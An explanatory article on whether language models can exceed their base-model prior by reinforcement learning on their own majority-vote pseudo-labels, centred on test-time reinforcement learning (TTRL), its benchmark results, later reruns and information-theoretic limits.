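# Whether a language model can exceed its own prior by training on its own unlabelled outputs, and what test-time reinforcement learning shows

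## What it would mean for a model to exceed its own prior

Self-training on unlabelled outputs is a way to improve a language model without an answer key. The model attempts each question many times, a scoring rule compares the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A common rule rewards every attempt that ends in the model's most frequent answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), does this on the same questions that the researchers then use to test the model.

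A model that trains on its own unlabelled outputs is given only questions, with no teacher, answer key or program to mark which attempts were right. Reported scores still rise a great deal, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model acquires reasoning ability that it lacked, while others think it only produces more reliably what it could already produce. Both views compare the trained model with the *base model*, which is the model before this training, and with its *prior*, the probabilities that the base model gives to possible outputs. But "could already produce" can be defined precisely in more than one way.

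### From probabilities to answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Multiplying these next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. In the standard form, which *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) sets out, the softmax first divides each score by a number T, the temperature:

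p(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

At temperature T = 1, sampling follows the model's own probabilities. Setting T to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In the extreme case, greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token.

On a mathematics problem, the output is usually a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer. Many different chains can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows a single chain and can miss the most probable answer. Majority voting looks for that answer by sampling many chains and taking the final answer that occurs most often. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022)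 introduced the technique. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) reported that voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% without changing the weights.

Wu, Sun and colleagues proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) that the accuracy of majority voting approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. That limit is the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most probable one. How quickly accuracy approaches it depends on the gap in probability between the correct answer and its closest rival. Huang, Li and colleagues showed in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) that the number of votes needed grows as one over the square of that gap, so halving the gap quadruples the votes needed. When a wrong answer is the most probable one, more votes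 make a wrong result more certain.

### Three scores for one model

*Pass@1* is the average share of attempts that are correct. *Pass@k* is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Maj@n* is the share of problems for which the most frequent answer in n attempts is correct.

If an attempt succeeds with known probability p, then k independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. But p is usually unknown, and substituting a measured success rate gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave the usual correction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex. They drew n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction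 is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. One of their example problems had a success probability of 0.005 per attempt. A single attempt (pass@1) would almost always fail, but a hundred attempts would include a success about 39% of the time.

Sampling temperature complicates comparisons because the best setting depends on how many samples are drawn. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where varied samples help because only one has to succeed.

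A made-up test of three problems shows how much the scores can differ. On problem A, the base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and the most likely wrong answer with probability 0.25. On problem B, those probabilities are 0.20 and 0.35. On both problems, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other answers. On problem C, the model never gives the correct answer.

| Problem | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | pass@1 | Majority of many samples | pass@8 |
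|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | correct | 0.983 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | wrong | 0.832 |
| C | 0 | any | 0 | wrong | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.605 |

The pass@8 entries are 1 − 0.6^8 for A and 1 − 0.8^8 for B. The same weights therefore score 0.20, 0.33 or 0.605, depending on the method of counting. The table's voting figures assume many samples; with 64 votes, the result on A is still wrong in somewhat under one case in ten. As k grows, pass@k climbs towards 2/3 while the vote stays at 1/3. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the mathematics model Minerva, describes this pattern in real data, where voting levelled off quickly and pass@k kept improving.

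The zero on problem C is an idealisation. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), an ordinary softmax gives every finite text some positive probability. In practice, saying that a model cannot solve a problem means that no solution appeared in a certain number of samples. A correct answer with probability 0.001 turns up about 3% of the time within 32 attempts and 64% of the time within 1,024.

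### How reinforcement learning moves the probabilities

Policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning discussed here, uses attempts sampled from the model itself. The algorithm converts each attempt's reward into an *advantage*, which is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse. It then changes the weights by the advantage times the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

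The methods differ in what they take as "expected". An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and samples a group of attempts at the same question, using their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage is then the attempt's reward minus that mean. Take ten attempts at problem A, scored against the true answer, of which four are correct. The mean is 0.4, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.49, giving about +1.22 and −0.82. Two mechanisms limit the size of the change: a cap on how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a reference model.

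Suppose ten attempts at problem C, again scored against the true answer, are all wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. Ten correct attempts would also give advantages of 0, since each reward of 1 would equal the mean. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that in either case the gradient is zero apart from the KL term. Some implementations save computation by discarding both kinds of group, and *NGRPO* (2025) describes one, DAPO, that does this before the update.

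GRPO therefore cannot directly reinforce a solution that the model never samples. But all problems share one set of weights, so an update from problem A can indirectly raise the probability of a correct answer on problem C.

### Four claims under one phrase

"Beyond the prior" can mean that the trained model beats the base model's pass@1. In the three-problem test, that requires an average above 0.20, which is easy. A model that always gave the base model's majority answer would score 1/3 on single attempts without solving any problem that the vote got wrong. Researchers call this shift of probability towards outputs the model already favours *sharpening*. Both sides of the dispute expect a higher pass@1, so that result alone cannot settle it.

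It can also mean that single attempts by the trained model beat the base model's maj@n, which here is 1/3. Perfectly imitating the old votes would not exceed that figure, but a model could exceed it without ever solving problem C. If training raised A to 1.00 and left B at 0.20, the average would be 0.40. If training also raised B to 1.00, the average would be 2/3, but the base model already answered B correctly in one sample out of five. Beating the vote therefore shows that training did more than copy the vote, but not that the trained model can solve problems the base model could not.

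That stronger claim, about problem C, is that the trained model solves problems the base model does not solve even in many samples. The usual test is pass@k at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues chose it for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) because a vote can miss a correct solution among the samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compare the two models problem by problem. They call the result preservation if both models find a solution, expansion if only the trained model does, and shrinkage if only the base model does. Expansion and shrinkage can cancel out, leaving pass@k unchanged.

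Whether a model appears to exceed its prior depends on the number of samples. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a label-free method raised pass@32 by 33.3 points on competition problems that the base model had never solved in 32 attempts. A correct answer with probability 0.01 will not appear in 32 attempts 72% of the time, so a good part of such a gain could come from answers the base model could already produce, but rarely. The paper also drew 64 new samples and found the trained model ahead at every k. This is better evidence, though 64 samples is still a small number for distinguishing rare answers from absent ones.

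A very large k has the opposite problem, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. On a four-option multiple-choice question, 32 blind guesses include the right letter 99.99% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. The base model in the three-problem test has a Cover@0.1 of 2/3 and a Cover@0.3 of 1/3. Cover@τ excludes most lucky guesses, but it also ignores rare solutions that may be sound.

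Finally, the phrase can mean improvement on problems outside the training set, which is independent of the other three meanings. A model could memorize the answer to problem C and improve at nothing else, or it could become slightly more reliable on thousands of unseen problems without solving any that were previously out of reach. The distinction matters particularly for test-time training, where the training and test questions are the same.

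Much of the dispute over self-training comes from confusing these claims. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found that reinforcement learning raised its model's majority-vote score but not its pass@k, and concluded that the gain did not seem to come from an improvement in fundamental capabilities. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found much the same in two small Qwen models trained on true answers: single-attempt and majority-vote accuracy rose, while pass@256 stayed level or fell slightly. By these measures, training made the models more accurate without letting them solve more problems.

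*KARL* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for knowledge tasks, deliberately combines two of the claims. Its criterion is that a new capability should raise the best-of-k score at every k. After training, the model scored higher with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. It also solved questions that the researchers had kept out of training because the base model failed on them. These results are good evidence of transfer to unseen questions, but weaker evidence about the base model's limits, because sixteen attempts are few.

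### Self-training before 2025

Training a model on its own reasoning is an older idea than TTRL. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues built the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (2022), on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The model wrote a chain of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept the chains that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the next chains. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

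STaR approximates a policy gradient in which correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. It ran into an early form of the difficulty in problem C. The loop stopped solving new training problems because the failed ones provided no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking it for reasoning that led to that answer, and training on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. STaR therefore relies on correct answers as well as the model's own outputs, both to filter the reasoning chains and to help generate them on the hardest problems.

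Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a model without the true answers. For each training question they sampled 32 chains from PaLM-540B, found the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on every chain that reached it, right or wrong. They relied on a pattern they saw on GSM8K, where answers reached by a larger share of chains were more often correct, so wrong majorities tended to contribute fewer chains to the training data. Single-attempt accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. The best sampling temperature for voting also rose, from 0.7 to 1.2. The researchers attributed this to a narrower output distribution, which suggests sharpening.

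They also tested the model on tasks that had contributed no training questions, and accuracy rose on all of them. The largest gains came on language-inference tests that resembled the training material. The gains were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points on the three tasks that the researchers considered significantly different from that material.

A model that learned its pseudo-labels perfectly would give its old majority answer every time. In the three-problem test, A would go to 1.00 and B to 0, for an average of 1/3, the same as the initial maj@n. Zuo and colleagues later called this initial score the upper limit of traditional self-training. The 2022 results only partly fit this limit. After training, single attempts scored just below the original 32-sample vote on GSM8K (73.5% against 74.4%) and two other test sets, but above it on the other three, by up to 3.9 points. The limit is strict only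 for questions whose pseudo-labels the model has trained on, and these test questions were new to it. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, so the limit should hold there, but Zuo and colleagues reported that their models also exceeded it.

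## How test-time reinforcement learning works and what it achieved

Zuo and colleagues released test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in April 2025 and presented it that year at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. It is a form of *test-time training*, which updates a model's weights using the unlabelled test inputs.

Most earlier forms of test-time training did not use reinforcement learning, but adjusted the weights to reduce a loss that needs no labels, usually to help a model cope with data unlike its training data. *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods from image recognition, as well as an exception, RLCF, which adapts an image encoder by reinforcement learning on feedback from larger models. Among the methods without reinforcement learning, TENT minimises the entropy of a classifier's output, which pushes the classifier to concentrate its probability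 on fewer classes. A language model gives probabilities for the next token rather than for a fixed list of classes, so the technique does not carry over directly. TTRL avoids this problem by taking a vote over complete answers.

### One training step

For each question in a batch, a training step runs as follows:

1. The current model writes 64 attempts, at a temperature of 0.6 (1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models with prior training in long reasoning).
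2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, y*, which training treats as if it were the true answer.
4. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches y* and 0 if it does not.
5. GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the 64 attempts. Voting with all 64 makes the pseudo-label steadier, and training on half of them saves computation.

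In symbols, let x be the question, y an attempt, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that attempt. The reward is

r(y, y*) = 1 if the final answer of y equals y*, and 0 otherwise

and the objective is to maximise its expected value:

max over θ of E[ r(y, y*) ], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

Training increases the expected reward by gradient ascent, θ ← θ + η ∇_θ E[ r(y, y*) ], where η is the learning rate. For a fixed majority answer y*, the expected reward is the probability that the model gives that answer. It is highest when every attempt gives y*, whether or not y* is correct.

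On problem A from the three-problem test, the vote usually picks the correct answer, and the rewards then match those from an answer key. On problem B, the most common wrong answer usually wins. Out of 32 attempts, about 11 give that answer and about 6 give the correct one. GRPO gives the 11 an advantage of about +1.4 and the other 21, including the 6 correct ones, about −0.7. Attempts with any other wrong answer still correctly earn a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

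TTRL differs most from training on true answers in Problem C, where every attempt is wrong. With an answer key, all the attempts would get the same reward, so GRPO would have no gradient. But the vote always selects an answer, so TTRL reinforces the most common wrong one. Its gradient is zero only when all the attempts agree.

At the next step the updated model votes again, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model does. The 2022 experiment with PaLM computed its labels only once, from the untrained model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much the fresh vote matters. They took Qwen3-4B-Base after 20 steps of majority-vote training and labelled its attempts first with its own votes, then with those of the untrained model. The two sets of labels were about equally accurate, with the majority correct on 35% of questions for the fresh labels and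 33% for the old ones. But the fresh labels gave 98% of the full update along the direction in which true answers would have moved the weights, while the old labels gave only 63%.

Zuo and colleagues ran 10 episodes, or passes through the questions, on a 500-question benchmark and 80 on a 30-question one. With one 64-sample vote per question in each pass, the 80 passes produce about 150,000 attempts, compared with 1,920 for voting once on each of the 30 questions.

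### Results on the test questions

Three of the four benchmarks cover mathematics. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a hard American school competition, AMC has 83 from easier contests in the same series, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. The fourth, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark and then tested it on the same questions. The scores below are pass@1 percentages before and after training, averaged over 16 sampled attempts per question.

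| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
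| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more of the 30 problems. The same model's score fell on GPQA, and the models that improved there gained little. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Most of these models started only a little above that, and a vote among answers that are close to guesses probably makes a poor pseudo-label.

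Some weaker models gained little or nothing on the hardest problems. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% on AIME, or roughly four correct attempts out of 480, to 0, though it gained about ten points on MATH-500. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct rose only from 1.9% to 2.5% on AIME. Models that had already undergone expensive training in long reasoning still improved. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME, and two others, including Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, gained about ten points each.

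The gain can also depend on how the model produces its test answers. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME both before and after TTRL, although its average score across sampled answers doubled. The untrained greedy score comes from another group's evaluation, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that training brought this model's sampled score closer to the one it already reached with greedy decoding.

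Zuo and colleagues also compared TTRL with models that other groups had trained on labelled problems. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with TTRL averaged 65.0% over the three mathematics benchmarks. Oat-Zero-7B, trained on 8,900 labelled problems, averaged 62.0%, and the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 3.1 million labelled examples, averaged 51.1%. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison seems unfair because TTRL, unlike the other methods, trains on the test questions.

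### Beating the initial vote

Zuo and colleagues reported that TTRL exceeded the initial model's majority-vote score (maj@n), which is the limit for a model that only learns to reproduce its original majority answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average score over 16 attempts after training was more than 20 points above the initial majority-vote score from 16 attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over 64 attempts after training was higher than the initial majority-vote score from 64 attempts on every benchmark in the comparison.

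Before training, the 7B model scored 46.7% on MATH-500 with single attempts and 66.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, a figure Wilson and colleagues quote from the TTRL paper. After training, it scored 83.4% and 85.2%. As a rough estimate, copying the old vote could account for 20 points of the 37-point gain in single-attempt accuracy, but not the other 17. The majority vote also improved, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

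Zuo and colleagues attribute this result to a feedback loop. The model uses the same weights for every question, so training on correct pseudo-labels for some questions can improve its answers to others, which makes later votes more accurate. The vote on one question cannot produce this result alone, because it reinforces whichever answer is already ahead.

The evidence from test-time reinforcement learning meets two of the four standards for exceeding the prior: the trained model beats the base model's pass@1, and its single attempts beat the base model's maj@n. It does not show that the model solved any problem like problem C, because problems like B can also gain a correct majority. Only pass@k at large k could distinguish the two cases. The 16-vote score is also easier to beat than the limit that voting approaches with more samples, since voting with 16 samples on problem A would give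 a wrong answer about one time in five.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller effect. They identified the MATH-500 problems that each model's majority vote solved before training, then tracked those problems through majority-vote training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came to solve about 90% of them, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct nearly all. Both models also occasionally solved problems outside this set, so the initial vote is not a strict limit, but most of the problems these two models solved after training were ones the vote had already solved.

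Some of TTRL's creators have since adopted a narrower interpretation. The 2025 paper spoke of "unbounded lifelong learning", but in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) concluded that rewards computed from a model's own outputs sharpen its initial distribution, amplifying existing preferences rather than producing new knowledge. They still consider such rewards useful for test-time training on small datasets.

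### Comparison with training on the true answers

Zuo and colleagues also deliberately trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers to MATH-500, the same benchmark used to test it. They called this run the empirical upper bound for TTRL, and TTRL's accuracy curve came close to it.

The result suggests that wrong pseudo-labels did little harm on this benchmark. Both runs beat the base model's pass@1, but this does not show that either solved problems the base model could not solve even with repeated sampling. GRPO depends on the solutions that the model samples, including when it is given the true answers, so two runs from the same starting weights may level off together because the same prior limits both. Both runs also trained on the test questions, so the comparison does not measure improvement on new problems.

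Wilson and colleagues made a similar comparison with separate test questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same 29,000 problems in the same order, once with majority votes as labels and once with true answers, and tested it on MATH-500, which had little overlap with the training problems. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote labels and by 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority-vote training thus produced about nine tenths of the true-answer gain in single-attempt accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy, which is what we would expect if it mainly sharpened the model. These were short runs on a single model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

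### Transfer and failed runs

To see whether TTRL helped only on its training questions, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others. Scores rose substantially on all of them. This meets the remaining standard, improvement on problems outside the training set, but it does not show how far the improvement extends beyond similar tests. The choice of algorithm made little difference on MATH-500, where GRPO, PPO and PRIME followed very similar curves.

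Li, Yue and Gao (2026), in *SelectTTRL*, ran TTRL on Qwen3-8B with a random 35% of each benchmark's questions and then tested the model on the full set. On MATH-500 it scored 86.7%, against 87.2% after training on every question. Zuo and colleagues had measured 82.3% for the untrained model under somewhat different settings, so much of the gain seems to have extended to questions the model hadn't trained on. The gap between partial and full training was larger on AIME 2024, where the scores were 36.0% and 40.4%.

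TTRL is sensitive to its settings. Zuo and colleagues showed two failed runs on AIME 2024, one with an unsuitable temperature and one with an unsuitable batch size. In both, entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, stayed high throughout training. For hard benchmarks, they recommend a sampling temperature of 1.0 over 0.6, because more varied attempts let the model draw on more of its prior knowledge. Small, difficult question sets also needed more training passes. Gains were smaller on harder MATH-500 questions, which they attributed to a lack of prior knowledge.

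Outside a benchmark, there is no answer key to show whether a run has failed, so Zuo and colleagues tracked three measures that need no labels: entropy, the average reward and the majority answer's share of the attempts. The reward and the majority share can mislead, however, because they also rise when a model converges on a wrong answer.

### Reruns on other models

Later groups have rerun TTRL as a baseline, mostly on instruction-tuned models. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) kept the original 64 votes and 32 training attempts. TTRL raised average pass@1 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model stayed at zero on AIME 2025.

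Qwen3-4B improved far more in the same experiments, from 19.3% to 57.6%. But its starting score on AMC was also 19.3%, whereas the larger Qwen3-8B started at 57.8% in the original TTRL tests. Unfinished or unreadable answers may explain that gap better than weak mathematics does. Lin and colleagues interpret most of TTRL's gains as sharpening on problems the models could already solve. They counted more problems on which the models got worse than problems the models newly learned to solve.

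Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, with five instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. They scored the final checkpoint rather than the best one, because a user without labels would not know when to stop training. Of the 30 TTRL runs, 23 finished above the untrained model, four finished below it and three collapsed before the end. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six benchmarks. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

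Even the successful runs often produced smaller gains than the headline results of 2025. On MATH-500, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct from 73.2% to 77.9%, whereas in the original experiments it raised the base model, which has no instruction tuning, from 32.7% to 73.0%. The base model therefore ended about where the instruction-tuned version started. The two experiments differ in the number of votes and other settings, but the pattern suggests that ordinary post-training also provides much of the base model's gain.

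### Images, audio and questions with several answers

Singh and colleagues extended the method to models that take both images and text. They reward each attempt by the share of attempts that give the same answer, so if the answer is "heron" in 8 of 32 attempts, each of those 8 gets 0.25. Less common answers get a smaller reward, but not zero. They also add a reward for low entropy across the attempts. As written, this term is the same for every attempt at a given question, so GRPO would cancel it when subtracting the group mean, and only the frequency reward would affect training.

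They trained on only 20 unlabelled test images per dataset and reported that, across 16 datasets, average gains were 24.6% on image recognition and 10.0% on visual questions. Training on a single image still produced recognition gains of up to 5.5%. With so few training images, nearly all the test images were new to the model. They concluded that training activates abilities the model had already acquired in pre-training.

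Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used 20 unlabelled samples in *TTRSD*, but they collected answers from the original image and from cropped and lower-resolution copies. The small model InternVL3-2B rose from 35.79% to 49.32% on MMMU, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise adapts a model on a small unlabelled set from the target task.

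*AQA-TTRL* (2025) applies pseudo-labels to questions about audio recordings and weights each update by confidence. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) applies the approach to speech recognition, with a reward based on the meaning of the audio and the text.

Majority voting is a poor fit for questions with several correct answers, because it rewards one of them and penalises the rest. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested TTRL on such tasks, including one that asks for the different three-dimensional structures consistent with limited evidence. They measured the average share of valid solutions that a model found in a fixed number of attempts. On the structure task, Qwen3-8B found 9.1% after TTRL, compared with 54.5% after training with a method that used true correctness labels and gave extra weight to rare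 solutions. In several settings of this task, the model's accuracy after TTRL was close to perfect even though it had settled on one dominant solution. On a set of mathematics problems with multiple solutions, Qwen3-1.7B found 34.4% of them after TTRL, fewer than before training.

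## What training on one's own outputs can add in theory

In the best-known TTRL result, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 tripled even though training used no ground-truth answers. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, seems to rule out such a gain. Several papers from 2026 use the theorem to argue that a model cannot learn anything new about a task from its own outputs.

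### The data processing argument

The argument concerns *mutual information*, the amount that one random quantity reveals about another. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about X in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty for someone who learns Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

A report of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit of information about the result if the report is always right. If it is right three times in four, it carries about 0.19 bits. The result of an unrelated toss carries none.

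Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as a photocopy depends on a scene only through the photograph. Such a sequence, X → Y → Z, is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality is I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that Y and Z together carry about X splits in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

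In a Markov chain, Z gives no information about X beyond what Y gives, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to self-training. X is the target ability and P_t is the model's weights after round t. The weights and some sampling noise produce the data Q_t, and training on those data produces the next weights, P_{t+1}. The chain is then

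X → P_t → (P_t, Q_t) → P_{t+1}

The noise is independent of X, so the weights and data together carry no more information about X than the weights alone. The inequality then gives I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X). Training therefore cannot add information about X, regardless of the algorithm or the number of rounds.

The proof treats the target ability X and the weights as random variables with a joint distribution. It also assumes that generation and training use no signal about X apart from the current weights, and that their randomness is independent of X. Li and colleagues call a loop information-open if it breaks the assumption about signals by using true answers or an outside check. They show that an outside signal S can raise the limit by I(X; S | P_t), the information S adds about X beyond what is already in the weights. A majority vote adds nothing by this measure because it is computed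 from the model's own samples.

The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so it does not by itself support Li and colleagues' prediction that a closed loop will collapse. In their version of the chain, each new model learns from synthetic data alone, so it loses whatever the sample missed. TTRL instead updates existing weights, which can retain knowledge that never appears in the samples.

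### What the inequality leaves out

TTRL does not quite fit the assumptions of Wang and colleagues, because its questions come from people, whereas the model in their loop writes its own. If U is the set of human-written questions, the limit rises by I(X; U | P_t). Questions can be informative even without answers. They show which topics and formats matter, a multiple-choice question usually lists the right answer among its options, and one exam question sometimes reveals the answer to another. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) cite a result that unlabelled data reduces the number of examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor in the worst case, although that factor can be large for high-dimensional data. Thirty competition problems probably reveal little about their own solutions, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain a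 threefold gain.

A bigger problem is that mutual information does not measure accuracy. If a model gets every yes-or-no question wrong, its answers carry complete information about the right ones, because anyone who knew they were always wrong could reverse them. On problem A from the three-problem test, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.40 to 1.00 multiplies single-attempt accuracy by 2.5 and requires knowing only which answer the model already favours. The inequality therefore does not rule out ordinary sharpening. For example, Wang and colleagues' own comparison shows that R-Zero, a method in which the model writes questions and learns from its majority answers, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 48.9%.

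Shannon's theory also doesn't account for the computation needed to derive a result. The product of 17 and 23 is not random, so its entropy is zero and nothing can carry information about it. For all mathematical truths, the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which trained without human games. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so by Shannon's measure a program that starts from the rules learns next to nothing from playing itself. Yet AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way.

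Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, who are sceptical of self-improvement, nevertheless treat the inequality as a ceiling that cannot settle which methods work. Their example is a search through n positions, one of which holds a mark. The full list determines where the mark is, but someone who has inspected only b positions has on average learned

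log2 n − ((n − b) / n) · log2(n − b) bits

Inspecting a list of eight positions raises the available information from 0 bits at the start to 2 bits after four inspections and 3 bits at the end, even though the list never changes.

Some researchers define information relative to what a particular learner can compute. One such measure, predictive V-information, replaces the ideal predictor in Shannon's definition with the best predictor from a limited family V. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains that computation can create information in this sense, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. For example, an encrypted message may completely determine the original text and still be useless to a reader without the key. Decrypting it greatly increases the information that reader can use, though it adds no Shannon information.

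Finzi and colleagues propose a related measure, *epiplexity*. Within a fixed computing budget, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the model itself and the errors left over after its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the model part, and the leftover part looks like noise to a learner with that budget. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch cells on a grid on and off, and moving shapes emerge that are not written into the rules. A learner that cannot simulate every cell does better by learning about these shapes, so it can learn more structure than the generating program contains.

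*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to models that train on their own data. Useful practice data are of intermediate difficulty, because a model has little left to learn from data that are too simple and cannot distinguish data that are too hard from noise. But epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure a model learns is true or relevant to a given task, and Finzi and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a gain on any particular task.

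The data processing inequality rules out learning facts that neither the weights nor the questions determine, such as the result of a private coin toss or an event after the training data ended, but it allows a model to work out the consequences of what its weights already contain. The model may even learn to solve problem C, which the base model never answers correctly, if the weights contain the steps needed to derive the answer. A model could therefore exceed its prior without violating the inequality, because the limit applies to the information in the weights, while the prior is only what the model tends to write when sampled.

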